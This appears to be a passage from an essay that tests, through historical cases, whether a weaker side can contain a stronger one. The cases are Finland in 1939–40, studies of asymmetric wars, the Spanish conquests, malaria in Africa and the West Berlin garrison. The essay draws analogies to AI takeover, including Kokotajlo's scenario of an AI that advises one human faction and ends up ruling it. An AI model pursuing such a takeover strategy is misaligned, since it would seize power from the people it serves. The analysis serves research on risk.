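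The peace treaty nevertheless gave the Soviet Union more than it had asked for in October. Finland lost the whole Isthmus, including Viipuri, its second-largest city, the entire shore of Lake Ladoga, and land further north, and it had to lease out Hanko. The Finnish commander, Gustaf Mannerheim, had favoured a deal before the war and now urged his government to make peace while it still had an army to bargain with. Estimates of how much longer that army could have held out range from a few days to a couple of months.

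Finland's defence failed to prevent the loss of the Isthmus but succeeded in preventing Soviet control of the country, so whether it counts as containment depends on which harm we mean. On the second day of the war, the Soviet Union set up a puppet government under a Finnish communist, Otto Kuusinen. It dropped that government in late January and offered to negotiate with the real one, after the defeats in the forest but before the breakthrough at Summa. This timing suggests that Finnish resistance changed what the Soviet leaders were willing to settle for.

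Historians still disagree about whether Stalin ever meant to take all of Finland. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet pressure in the autumn of 1939 and signed military pacts that allowed Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union occupied all three in 1940. Their fate suggests that Finland was right to fight, but the comparison is imperfect because Soviet negotiators soon dropped their demand for a pact with Finland and asked for an exchange of land instead. Finland might have kept both its independence and Viipuri by accepting the exchange.

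The settlement also left Finland easier to attack, because its best defensive ground was now on the Soviet side of the border. Finland went to war again in June 1941, this time alongside Germany, and lost more territory in the 1944 armistice. It was still independent when the Second World War ended. A weaker party can evidently survive a partial defeat, although each concession may make the next defence harder.

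### How often the weaker side wins

One war cannot show how often such defences work. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked for a general answer in 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. The study measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. It then halves the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. With *P* for population and *F* for armed forces, a war counts as unequal when

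(½ × *P*strong × *F*strong) / (*P*weak × *F*weak) ≥ 5.

In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. The threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because multiplying population by troops exaggerates differences. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy already passes it.

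The weaker side succeeded in nearly 30% of these wars, and its record improved over time. The table's success rates by period come from Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title, and its figures on how often the two sides used opposite kinds of strategy come from the article.

| Period | Weaker side succeeded | Sides used opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
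| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1990s | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The study counts stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as failures for the stronger side, but it counts the Winter War as a Soviet victory. As a measure of containment, this coding therefore gives the weaker side too much credit in some wars and records others as defeats even though the weaker country survived, as Finland did.

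The sample also leaves out weak states that gave in without fighting. A conflict counts as a war only if it averages at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so the surrender of the three Baltic states does not appear. If weak states tend to fight when they have some chance and give in when they have none, the 30% figure overstates how often a weak state can resist a strong one.

### Matching and opposite strategies

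Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or blocking its army. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will. For the weaker side, this means guerrilla warfare, in which small forces avoid pitched battles and inflict losses over a long period. For the stronger side, it means what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, which is systematically violating the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians.

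When both sides fight directly, the weaker one has no protection from the difference in power and should lose quickly. A regular army hunting guerrillas finds few targets, so the war lasts far longer than the public at home expected, and pressure grows to end it. Bombing civilians to coerce a country that defends itself with a regular army also tends to fail, because it stiffens resistance. But brutality against guerrillas often works in military terms, because it destroys the civilian support they depend on.

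The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, while the weaker side won 63% of those in which the two sides used opposite kinds. Wars with opposite strategies lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for the others. Finland fits the pattern quite well, since it lost the direct fighting on the Isthmus and did best with raids in the forest, although the terrain also differed between the two areas.

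This result calls for caution. Only 22 of the wars in the study's appendix involved opposite strategies. The appendix gives a strategy for 49 of the successes by weaker sides, and 35 of those came in wars where the strategies matched, which the theory predicts the weaker side will lose. These include the Algerian war against France and the Afghan war against the Soviet Union. The article also treats the American war in Vietnam as a case of opposite strategies, but its appendix lists it as a case of matching ones. Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide and a population willing to help them, so sides that choose guerrilla warfare may do well partly because they already had those advantages.

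The weaker side's success rate rose from 12% in the first period to 51% in the last, and changes in strategy explain little of that rise. The success rate was 39 percentage points higher when the two sides used opposite strategies than when they used matching ones, but the share of wars with opposite strategies rose by only about 16 points. At those average rates, the shift would have added about six points to the weaker side's success rate.

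### Mack's theory of unequal stakes

The political scientist Andrew Mack offered a different explanation in his 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. In Arreguín-Toft's summary, Mack argues that the difference in power makes the stronger side care less about winning, because its survival is not in danger. The weaker side is fighting for its existence and will accept much greater losses. As the stronger side's losses mount, voters in a democracy, or rival elites in a dictatorship, force it to give up before it has been defeated militarily.

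Arreguín-Toft raises three objections:

- Power is a poor guide to how much a state cares. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed that the sea route to India, and so its empire, depended on the outcome. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their country's credibility everywhere.
- Public impatience takes time to build, and the theory does not explain why some unequal wars end in weeks and others last for years.
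- If the difference in power determines how much each side cares, wars with a similar difference should have turned out much the same in 1850 and 1970. They did not.

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because Mack's mechanism also depends on how easily a public can force its government to stop fighting, and that may have changed a great deal in a century. Arreguín-Toft still keeps much of the theory. He argues that public impatience defeats the stronger side only when victory takes longer than people were led to expect. On his account, American forces had beaten the North militarily by 1969, but the United States still withdrew from Vietnam in 1973 because its public had turned against the war.

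### Later tests

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson objected to combining guerrilla and conventional wars in one sample, since the causes of victory may differ between them. Their paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) therefore covers only insurgencies, in which rebels used guerrilla warfare against a government or an occupier. They found the same trend in 286 cases from 1800 to 2005. Great powers beat the insurgents in 81% of cases before the First World War and 40% afterwards, while the rate for other states fell from 80% to 33%. Draws count as failures for the state here too.

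Their explanation is that armies became mechanised. Nineteenth-century soldiers got most of their food from the people around them, often by force, and in doing so learned the local language, the local quarrels and who was helping the rebels. A modern army brings its supplies with it and travels in vehicles, so it learns much less. It then struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, hurts the wrong people and creates new enemies. In the statistical tests, states with more mechanised armies lost more often, as did occupiers and states whose opponents had foreign support. If this is right, the mechanisation that made these armies stronger also deprived them of knowledge they needed. Ryan Van Wie, who later studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, concludes that how commanders use their forces matters as well as how mechanised those forces are.

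Lyall and Wilson found no support for the common view that rough terrain helps insurgents. Finland's war was mostly between regular armies, so this does not contradict the Finnish case, but it is a reason not to credit the forest alone for Finland's defense. A determined enemy can also remove the cover that terrain provides. From 1830 the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, held off the Russian Empire from mountain fortresses behind the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut the forests down and brought up heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in 1859.

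The end of the European empires accounts for some of the trend. *Paths to Victory*, a study of 71 insurgencies by the research organisation RAND, excludes 12 of them from its statistical analysis because its researchers judged that the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome, whatever the armies did. Yuri Zhukov examined almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely than other states to defeat insurgents, though the type of government was not necessarily the strongest predictor. His finding is evidence against another popular explanation, that democracies are too squeamish to win such wars.

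Some writers doubt that these weaker sides were weak. Barclay Bram Shoemaker argues that material resources predict little about who wins and that the best-adapted side wins. This is a fair criticism of measuring strength by resources, but if "stronger" means whichever side won, then a weaker side can never win by definition, and no war could test whether one can. The superiority thesis would also become true by definition if its supporters treated every successful defender as the more intelligent party.

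### Opponents who could afford to lose

All these figures compare soldiers and populations. They include technology only as something that multiplies or reduces the effect of numbers, and they do not measure intelligence. A 30% success rate against an enemy with more soldiers is therefore not a valid estimate of the odds against an enemy that plans far better.

The stronger side could also usually stop fighting without being destroyed. France gave up Algeria and the United States left Vietnam, and both remained great powers. The Soviet Union could end the Winter War once it had the land around Leningrad. In Mack's theory, the weaker side wins because its opponent has other priorities. An opponent that saw the weaker side's existence as a threat would have much less reason to withdraw.

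Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their families, farms and towns within its reach. In March 1900, after the British had captured one of the Boer capitals, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Faith in British restraint was the deciding factor in their choice to fight on as guerrillas. The British later put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost the war. Arreguín-Toft warns that guerrilla warfare can bring losses too great to bear when the enemy shows no restraint or wants to destroy the population itself. The hostile superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be such an enemy, and it would face no pressure from war-weary voters to stop fighting.

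## European conquest in the Americas and its delay in tropical Africa

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards at a time overthrew the two largest states in the Americas. The Portuguese had similar ships and weapons and had reached tropical Africa decades earlier, yet they conquered very little of it, and most of the interior stayed independent until the 1880s. In both places the Europeans had better weapons and ships and more experience of overseas war, but usually far fewer men. Because the attackers were so similar, most of the difference in outcome probably came from the places they attacked.

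### Three conquests by small forces

The American conquests are some of the best historical evidence for the superiority thesis. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses them to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a large part of the world, and that an AI might do the same.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and destroyed his ships so that nobody could turn back. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, some cities fought Cortés and others joined him because they resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and gave orders through him. A Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's then came to arrest him for mounting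 an illegal expedition. He marched back to the coast, defeated it and added the survivors to his army.

The capital rebelled, and in mid-1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and organised a wider uprising from there. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. After winning, the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

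Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He told the victor, Emperor Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. Atahualpa's armies held back, perhaps because they feared getting him killed. Pizarro ruled through him for months, then murdered him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca resistance ended in 1572.

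In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan Portugal's seizure of strategic ports, rather than an empire, around the Indian Ocean, which had the most valuable trade in the world. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, as well as local allies. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war had weakened them. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success because his attack on Aden failed that year.

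### Experience as an advantage

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never met an enemy from overseas.

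In a follow-up post, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions before reading a long history of both conquests, then scored them. The history supported the point about experience. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro past their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush and kept obeying their emperor after he was captured. The Aztecs gathered excellent intelligence on Cortés from his arrival, but they learned about cavalry, cannon and night fighting only by losing battles. Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most useful Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, but thought the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might belong higher.

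The conquests are therefore evidence about a gap in knowledge more than a gap in intelligence. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might substitute for the kind of experience the Spaniards had. That is plausible, since a fast learner needs less experience, but the conquests of Mexico and Peru don't test it. Defenders can also close a gap in knowledge. Kokotajlo guesses that the Aztecs would have crushed Cortés, and much larger invasions after him, if they had been able to watch the Spaniards in the Caribbean for twenty years.

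### Who did the conquering

Many historians reject the question of how so few Spaniards beat such large empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the conquests and calls the question misleading. In one of them, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall argues that many of the conquerors were Black Africans and many more were Indigenous. Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who sought out the Spaniards. Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, in which the Tlaxcalans and others used the Spaniards for their own ends.

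Kokotajlo's own figures support these historians. In those figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan, and the two sides were roughly similar in size.

But the alliances make the case more worrying in another way. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small and beat one rival at a time, gaining allies with each victory. On this view, an AI would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined. It might begin by advising one human faction and end up as that faction's real ruler. In the notation used earlier for the parity version of the thesis, a city that changed sides lowered *D*, the defenders' total, and raised *A*, the attackers'. Adding up the strength of everyone who would lose from a conquest overstates the defence if some of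 them can expect to gain from it at first. The Tlaxcalans did gain, since Spain gave them favoured treatment, but they also ended up under Spanish rule.

Other expeditions did much worse. Kokotajlo estimates that between six and twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and says that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. He lost many of his people in the Andean snow and arrived to find that another Spaniard had already founded a city there. Kokotajlo responds to the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that the Americas had no other empires as large as these two. That is fair for empires, but smaller and more loosely organized societies were often harder to conquer.

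### How much smallpox explains

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Europeans had lived with smallpox for centuries and many were immune, whereas nobody in the Americas was. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did and killed the reigning emperor and his heir. Pizarro then exploited the civil war over the succession. In Mexico, smallpox struck in 1520, between the Spaniards' flight from Tenochtitlan and their return.

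Kokotajlo at first conceded that small forces might win only "in times of chaos & disruption", but changed his mind after reading three histories. The best argument for doing so is the timing in Mexico, because Cortés held the emperor and had allied with Tlaxcala before the smallpox epidemic. The epidemic also killed some of his Tlaxcalan allies, including some of their leaders. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. He thinks a smaller population and an ordinary civil war would have given Pizarro the same opportunity in Peru.

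This reply is only partly convincing. Those scored predictions rely on a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott, whose influence Dyck wants historians to shake off. Dyck complains that many accounts of the conquest rework Cortés's own letters with little criticism, and Kokotajlo's statement that Cortés "ruled all Mexico" before the epidemic overstates the control he had from holding a hostage in a palace. An epidemic that kills most of a population also kills commanders, starts quarrels over who succeeds them and leaves fields untended, so it weakens the defenders by more than the proportional loss of soldiers. Still, the historians Dyck reviews do not make disease the main cause either. R. Alan Covey, who writes on the fall of the Incas, plays down both disease and technology, and notes that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

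### The Mapuche frontier

In what is now southern Chile, the Spaniards met the Mapuche, who had no emperor or capital to seize. The Spaniards founded seven towns south of the Biobío river in the second half of the sixteenth century. The Mapuche captured and bred horses and became skilled cavalry, acquiring the technology that Kokotajlo ranks first among the Spaniards' advantages.

In December 1598, some 600 Mapuche warriors ambushed the governor of Chile and his force of about 50 Spaniards and 300 native auxiliaries at Curalaba, killing nearly all of them. By 1604, the uprising that followed had destroyed all seven Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Spain then paid for a standing army of about 1,500 men, a rarity in the Americas, and accepted the river as a frontier. It confirmed the arrangement at a treaty meeting at Quilín in 1641. Americas Quarterly describes the result as official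 recognition of an independent people, which no other Indigenous group ever received from the Spanish crown. *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641* (Machuca-Sierra and Gloël, 2025) examines whether the meeting recognised Mapuche sovereignty or continued older Castilian practice. The frontier held, and when war broke out again in 1769, hundreds of professional soldiers from Europe could not subdue the Mapuche. Independent Chile finally occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

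Claire Zabel compared three other colonial conflicts in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* and concluded that weaker peoples do better if the technological gap is small and if they quickly adopt the stronger side's technology, coordinate well and show that they can make conquest costly. The Mapuche met most of these conditions, but coordination could also be a weakness. Pizarro paralysed the highly coordinated Inca state by seizing its emperor.

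The Mapuche also had time to adapt. Nearly fifty years passed between the first Spanish campaigns and Curalaba, while Tenochtitlan fell in just over two years. Horses also suited defenders who learned slowly, because an army that captures a few can breed more. Copying an enemy's technology is a much weaker defence if the enemy improves it faster than the defenders can learn to use it.

### Disease as a barrier in Africa

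The Portuguese had explored the coast of tropical Africa before Columbus sailed, so they could have tried to build an empire there first. The historian Daniel Headrick concludes that disease explains their failure to repeat Spain's success better than technology does. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to a history of Western imperialism, he writes that disease, especially malaria, had closed Africa to Europeans for four centuries. If disease kept the Portuguese out, Africa doesn't count against Kokotajlo's argument that a small military advantage is often enough for conquest. The Spanish victories would look more like luck if African armies had kept the Portuguese out.

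*The White Man's Grave* (Curtin 1961) describes how malaria acted as a barrier to Europeans in West Africa. The region's mosquitoes are among the most efficient carriers of malaria, and the most common malaria parasite there is among the deadliest. Almost everyone who spent a year there was bitten by an infected mosquito, and in some places people got up to a hundred such bites a year. Local children caught malaria soon after birth, and a great many died. Those who survived had partial immunity for as long as new bites renewed it. Europeans who came as adults had their first infection without this immunity.

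Yellow fever, by contrast, is milder in children, and anyone who recovers is immune for life, so most African adults were safe from it. It flared up every five to ten years, when enough Europeans without immunity had arrived for it to spread among them.

Curtin gives these annual death rates for Europeans in West Africa:

| Group | Period | Deaths per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers in their first year | Late 18th century | 300–700 |
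| Those who survived the first year | Late 18th century | 80–120 |
| British enlisted soldiers | 1819–36 | 483 |
| British army officers | 1819–36 | 209 |
| Royal Navy's African squadron | 1825–45 | 65 |
| Royal Navy's African squadron | 1858–67 | 27 |
| Officials on the Gold Coast (now Ghana) | 1881–97 | 76 |
| Officials in Lagos | 1881–97 | 53 |

Cortés needed a little over two years to take Tenochtitlan. If his original 500 men had died at the rate of British soldiers in West Africa, only about 134 would have been alive after two years, even without any fighting. In 1792, 269 British colonists set out for Bulama, an island off the West African coast. By November 1793 all but nine had died or deserted.

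European doctors made things worse. Cinchona bark, which contains quinine, works against malaria, and in 1768 the physician James Lind recommended regular doses of it. But doctors did not reliably tell malaria from yellow fever, against which the bark does nothing. In the 1790s one doctor tried it in a yellow fever outbreak, and it began to go out of favour. By the 1820s the standard treatment was to drain as much as 100 of the body's roughly 180 ounces of blood and to give large doses of a mercury compound. Curtin thinks the treatment caused some of the deaths. In 1830 the British government decided to withdraw as many Europeans as it could from Sierra Leone, its main West African colony.

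African states were a barrier too. One reader of Kokotajlo's predictions described Europeans in Africa around 1800 as "mostly supplicants to local powers". In 1824 the army of Asante, a kingdom inland from the Gold Coast, destroyed a British-led force and killed the British governor. Disease and African armies reinforced each other, since disease kept Europe's coastal garrisons small and sickly, and a kingdom with thousands of soldiers had little to fear from them. It is therefore hard to say how well either would have held Europeans back alone.

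Fever prevented Europeans from conquering the interior, but it did not stop people there from trading with the coast. European traders stayed on their ships or in coastal forts and bought captives from African merchants and rulers. European ships carried more than 12 million people into slavery across the Atlantic.

### Two expeditions up the Niger

In 1841 the British government sent three steamships up the Niger river to promote Christianity and replace the slave trade with other commerce. The planners knew about the fevers and prepared carefully. Most doctors blamed miasma, or bad air from marshes, so the ships had elaborate ventilation systems to purify the air (Gillin, *Science on the Niger*, 2018). The planners also intended to steam quickly past the swampy delta to the drier country inland, which they expected to be safe. But the filters did not stop mosquitoes, and infected bites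 are at least as common in the savanna as in the forest. Thirty-five percent of the Europeans on the expedition died.

The expedition's surgeons had permission to give quinine, which chemists had isolated from the bark in 1820. One of them, T. R. H. Thomson, reported in *The Lancet* in 1846 that the drug would have worked better in larger doses than the two or three grains he gave. Thomson kept experimenting on himself and found that six to ten grains a day gave the best protection. He had no fever in Africa, but came down with malaria after he went home and stopped taking the drug. In 1847 the naval doctor Alexander Bryson compared the records of many ships and showed that crews who regularly took quinine fell ill and died less often. The navy and army soon recommended it.

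In 1854 a second expedition, under William Baikie, took the steamer *Pleiad* up the Niger and its tributary the Benue with Bryson's medical instructions. It carried 12 Europeans and went about 250 miles further up the Benue than the earlier expedition, according to *Relações comerciais e diplomáticas Anglo-africanas* (2016). Nobody died of fever. If each of the 12 had independently faced a 35% risk of death, the chance of all surviving would have been about 0.6%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but quinine was not the only change. Doctors had also largely given up heavy bleeding and mercury, and Baikie at first gave more credit to travelling in the right season.

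The British found ways to limit deaths from disease before scientists established, at the end of the century, that mosquitoes carried malaria. The navy had also learned by trial and error to anchor at least a mile from shore, to limit trips up rivers and to sail for a colder climate at the first sign of yellow fever. Its death rate fell from 58 per thousand in 1840–42 to 27 in 1846–48.

### Steamers, machine guns and partition

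Besides surviving, Europeans needed better transport and weapons. Steamboats could carry men, supplies and guns up rivers that sailing ships could not enter. Weapons changed even more. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article by Headrick, the British army used a musket until the 1830s much like the one it had carried in 1704. Many African armies had muskets as well. Rifles loaded from the rear, which fired faster and further, then gave Europeans a large advantage, and the Maxim machine gun added to it from the 1880s. In 1874, fifty years after Asante had killed the governor, a British force with quinine and the new rifles burned the Asante capital.

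European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory at a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, and by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. African armies suffered especially badly when they charged, as at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, where an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. Forces that fought as guerrillas or obtained modern weapons were much harder to beat. Ethiopia, which had bought large numbers of rifles and had a far bigger army than the Italians, defeated their invasion at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence for another forty years.

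### Was quinine necessary?

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Headrick counted quinine among the main technologies behind the conquest of Africa. He writes that historians now widely accept technology as a "necessary, if not sufficient" explanation for the conquest. Curtin more cautiously called better medicine a "permissive factor", without which African history would have gone very differently, but he did not think it directly caused the partition.

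The French record is awkward for both of them. In *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983), William Cohen found that French forces made surprisingly little use of quinine even into the twentieth century, and that many soldiers kept dying of malaria while the empire steadily expanded. The death rate among the French in one campaign in the western Sudan, the inland region south of the Sahara, was 280 per thousand. France coped by recruiting Africans from conquered territories to conquer others. Fewer Europeans fought, so fewer died, and once a colony was secure, better housing and transport made it healthier. Cohen therefore argues that conquest lowered the death rate, rather than a lower death rate making conquest possible.

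Cohen's evidence shows that an army could conquer a large part of Africa without much quinine. Disease may still have been a serious obstacle earlier, because the French had nineteenth-century weapons and accepted losses that had driven the British to retreat in 1830. Disease is better understood as a source of European losses than as an absolute barrier. Quinine reduced those losses for the British, and the use of African recruits reduced them for the French. Rivalry between European states probably also made governments willing to accept greater losses.

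Like Cortés in Mexico, the French were a small group of outsiders who did most of their fighting through local people. In Africa, these local people also had some of the immunity that the outsiders lacked. A barrier that stops only outsiders may therefore fail if they can recruit people who already live behind it.

### Why the barrier failed so quickly

Disease helped keep Europeans out of most of tropical Africa for about four centuries, longer than most fortifications or treaties last. African rulers had not designed this defence, and most could not have known how much they depended on it. When quinine weakened it, they had no way to restore it, and it failed within a few decades. They had only that long to find a replacement, such as the rifles Ethiopia bought.

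How long such a barrier lasts depends on how fast the stronger side learns. Europeans learned slowly because each experiment required an expedition in which people died, because they had the wrong theory of disease, and because their doctors abandoned a useful drug for a generation. An adversary that could run many experiments at once and interpret them correctly might have learned much faster. The barrier's centuries of success in Africa were little evidence of how much longer it would last, because most of the attackers who failed had never taken quinine every day. A cipher can also fail suddenly when someone finds a new way to break it.

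## West Berlin and the tripwire garrison

American, British and French troops occupied the western half of Berlin after the Second World War. It lay about 160 kilometres inside the Soviet zone of Germany, where the Soviet Union could deploy far more force than they could. The Western garrison was far too small to hold West Berlin, so it could protect the city only by changing what Soviet leaders expected to happen after an attack. Malaria, by contrast, killed Europeans in West Africa whether or not they believed in the danger.

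The three Western powers had up to 12,000 soldiers in West Berlin, about 7,000 of them American. The Soviet Union kept roughly 20 divisions, several hundred thousand men, in the surrounding territory and could block every road, railway and canal into the city. In a 1948 message quoted in AICGS's *Alliance Relations and Berlin* (2021), General Lucius Clay, who ran the American occupation, wrote that holding Berlin made no practical sense. He wanted to stay anyway because the city had become "a symbol of the American intent".

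### Two crises over the city

On 24 June 1948, during a dispute over a new currency, the Soviet Union cut all land links between Berlin and the Western zones of Germany. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, but this did not prevent the blockade. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the crisis, treats the timing as a puzzle, because the Soviet Union was making rapid progress on its own bomb and could have waited until it had one.

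An armed convoy might have forced the road open, but it would probably have had to fire first. Instead, the Western powers flew in more than two million tons of food and coal over about 15 months. The Soviet Union could have stopped the airlift by shooting down the unarmed transport planes, but chose not to. It lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The second crisis began in November 1958, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to withdraw their troops. According to George and Smoke (1974), the American government had considerable warning but did nothing beforehand to strengthen its position in Berlin. Months of diplomatic notes and talks then weakened the challenge, and Soviet leaders agreed to leave the main issues to a summit in 1960. When the summit collapsed, they waited for the next American president. Meanwhile, Soviet fighters buzzed Western aircraft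 in the air corridors and border officials slowed barge traffic, according to a history released by the CIA. The American garrison spent more time practising riot control and urban combat.

East Germany was losing huge numbers of people through West Berlin, so in August 1961 it closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall. The Western powers protested but left it standing. Over 13 years the Soviet side had blockaded West Berlin, threatened it and walled it off, but had never attacked the garrison.

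### What the soldiers were for

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to risk nuclear war over a distant city is harder to believe than a threat to defend one's own country. Soviet leaders might expect the Americans to choose peace once Berlin had fallen. Schelling's solution was for the Americans to make it hard for themselves to back down, and to do so before any attack. He asked what 7,000 American soldiers could do, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it nearly impossible for the American government to back down. A small force that serves this purpose is called a tripwire.

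For the tripwire to work, four things have to be true:

1. The line is visible. West Berlin was a tightly defined piece of ground with Western troops on it.
2. Nobody can deny that an attacker has crossed it. The Red Army could not take the city without fighting the garrison.
3. The defender has committed itself to respond. Backing down after the deaths of thousands of soldiers would ruin its reputation, above all with the Soviet leaders, who would then doubt its promises everywhere else.
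4. The attacker knows all this and believes it.

A loose commitment failed to prevent the Berlin Wall. The Western powers had clearly promised to defend West Berlin, but Schelling thought their commitment to the city as a whole was weak or ambiguous. They could interpret it as not requiring them to use force against the Wall, and the Soviets probably expected them to interpret it that way.

Schelling also borrows the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law. It belongs to whoever can still prevent a collision after the other party no longer can. Once the garrison was in place, only the Soviets could avoid a clash, by not attacking. The airlift had put them in a similar position, because they would have had to fire the first shot to stop it.

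The response did not have to be certain. Let *G* be what the attacker expects to gain, *C* the cost of the response and *p* the attacker's estimate of the chance that it comes. Deterrence holds when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war would do them a thousand times more harm than taking West Berlin would do them good, any chance of war above one in a thousand made an attack not worth the risk. Schelling accordingly describes the American threat as open-ended. The threat was only that the fighting might quickly get out of hand, and nobody had specified what the United States would do if it lost the city.

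### The case against small garrisons

Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that forces too small to affect the local fighting do little to deter an attack, partly because they doubt that soldiers' deaths commit a government to fight. The United States lost troops in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and withdrew from both without a public backlash. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Naval recruitment fell by 15%, which suggests that people were more afraid of dying at sea than eager for revenge.

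Their other objection is that an attacker who does expect a response may still try to win before it arrives, which strategists call a *fait accompli*. Once the attacker has taken the ground and dug in, the defender must either accept the loss or start a much harder war.

Korea is their best case. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September most of the Americans had left, and North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. Kim asked again in early 1950, promising victory within days. Stalin approved the plan in April, saying that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". North Korea invaded on 25 June.

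The comparison is useful because the same two leaders considered nearly the same attack twice. But the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists had won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the invasion. The United States did intervene, on a large scale, so Stalin underestimated either its willingness or its speed. Schelling thought that nobody could have predicted the American decision with confidence in May 1950, which would mean that South Korea lacked an American commitment as well as American troops.

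In their third case, Belgium in 1914, Britain had no troops in place. Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium. Its generals assumed that Britain would eventually fight, but they went ahead because they expected British troops to arrive too late. A token British force would only have confirmed what they already assumed, but Reiter and Poast think that a force large enough to slow the march would have deterred them. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army were present. This is good evidence that speed mattered to German planners, but it doesn't prove that they would have called off the war.

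Archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin. The East German and Soviet governments discussed refugees, diplomatic recognition and closing off access to the city, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. Poast and Reiter (2021) make the same point about both crises in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, and conclude that the garrison deterred nothing because no attack was planned. That goes slightly too far, because an effective deterrent might keep leaders from ever considering an attack. But Berlin is still poor evidence for tripwires, because the archives would look the same if the Soviets had never wanted the city enough to fight for it.

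### Would the public demand a war?

Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, also political scientists, used surveys to test how Americans would react. In the first survey, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), they gave 1,200 people five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They varied 15 details at random to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

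| Detail of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the country | No troops | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops | No troops | about +3 |
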